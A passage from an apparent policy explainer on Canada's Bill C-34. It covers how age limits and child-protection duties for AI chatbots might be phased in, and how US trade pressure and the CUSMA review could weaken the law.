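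Laidlaw's sequence would suit chatbots even better than social media, because the main question about chatbots is whether their safeguards work in long conversations. The Commission would need time to test that. An age limit could then apply to products that failed, while students using safer ones would keep their access.

The current bill would not exclude anyone from chatbots during the gap, but it would do little to protect children. Cabinet could bring the duty to interrupt conversations about suicide into force fairly early, once it had decided which chatbots were large enough to regulate. The child-protection features would have to wait for the Commission's regulations, and companies would face no penalties until there was a Commission to impose them.

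### Could American trade pressure stop it?

The United States has already persuaded Canada to back down on other digital policies. Ottawa scrapped its tax on digital services, and in June it was expected to tell its broadcasting regulator to reverse a decision that made American streaming companies put 15% of their Canadian revenue towards Canadian content. Donald Trump has also signalled he is willing to fight other countries' social media bans.

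Miller ruled out a similar concession over Bill C-34, according to CP24's *‘Kids just aren’t on the bargaining table’* (2026), whose title quotes him. He said that protecting children was different from dividing up an industry's money, and that he believed the American government wanted to protect children too.

Some evidence supports that distinction. In August the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his government's main concern about Canada's streaming rules was the money. But the Canadian Shield Institute's *Canadian sovereignty is an American trade irritant* (2026) notes that his office had taken a tougher position in March, in a report on foreign trade barriers. The institute says Washington increasingly treats other countries' digital rules as discrimination, because American companies dominate the industry.

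A chatbot age limit would mainly affect American companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI. But the US government would have trouble arguing that the limit is hostile to American business, because New York and California restrict chatbots for minors and two US senators have proposed banning under-18s from companion chatbots.

The pressure is unlikely to end when the bill passes. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, so the three countries will review it every year (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). Several of those reviews could happen while cabinet is deciding which services to name. A future government could give in to the pressure without repealing anything, by leaving a company off the list. A chatbot limit built the same way would have the same weakness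 unless Parliament wrote the covered services into the Act.
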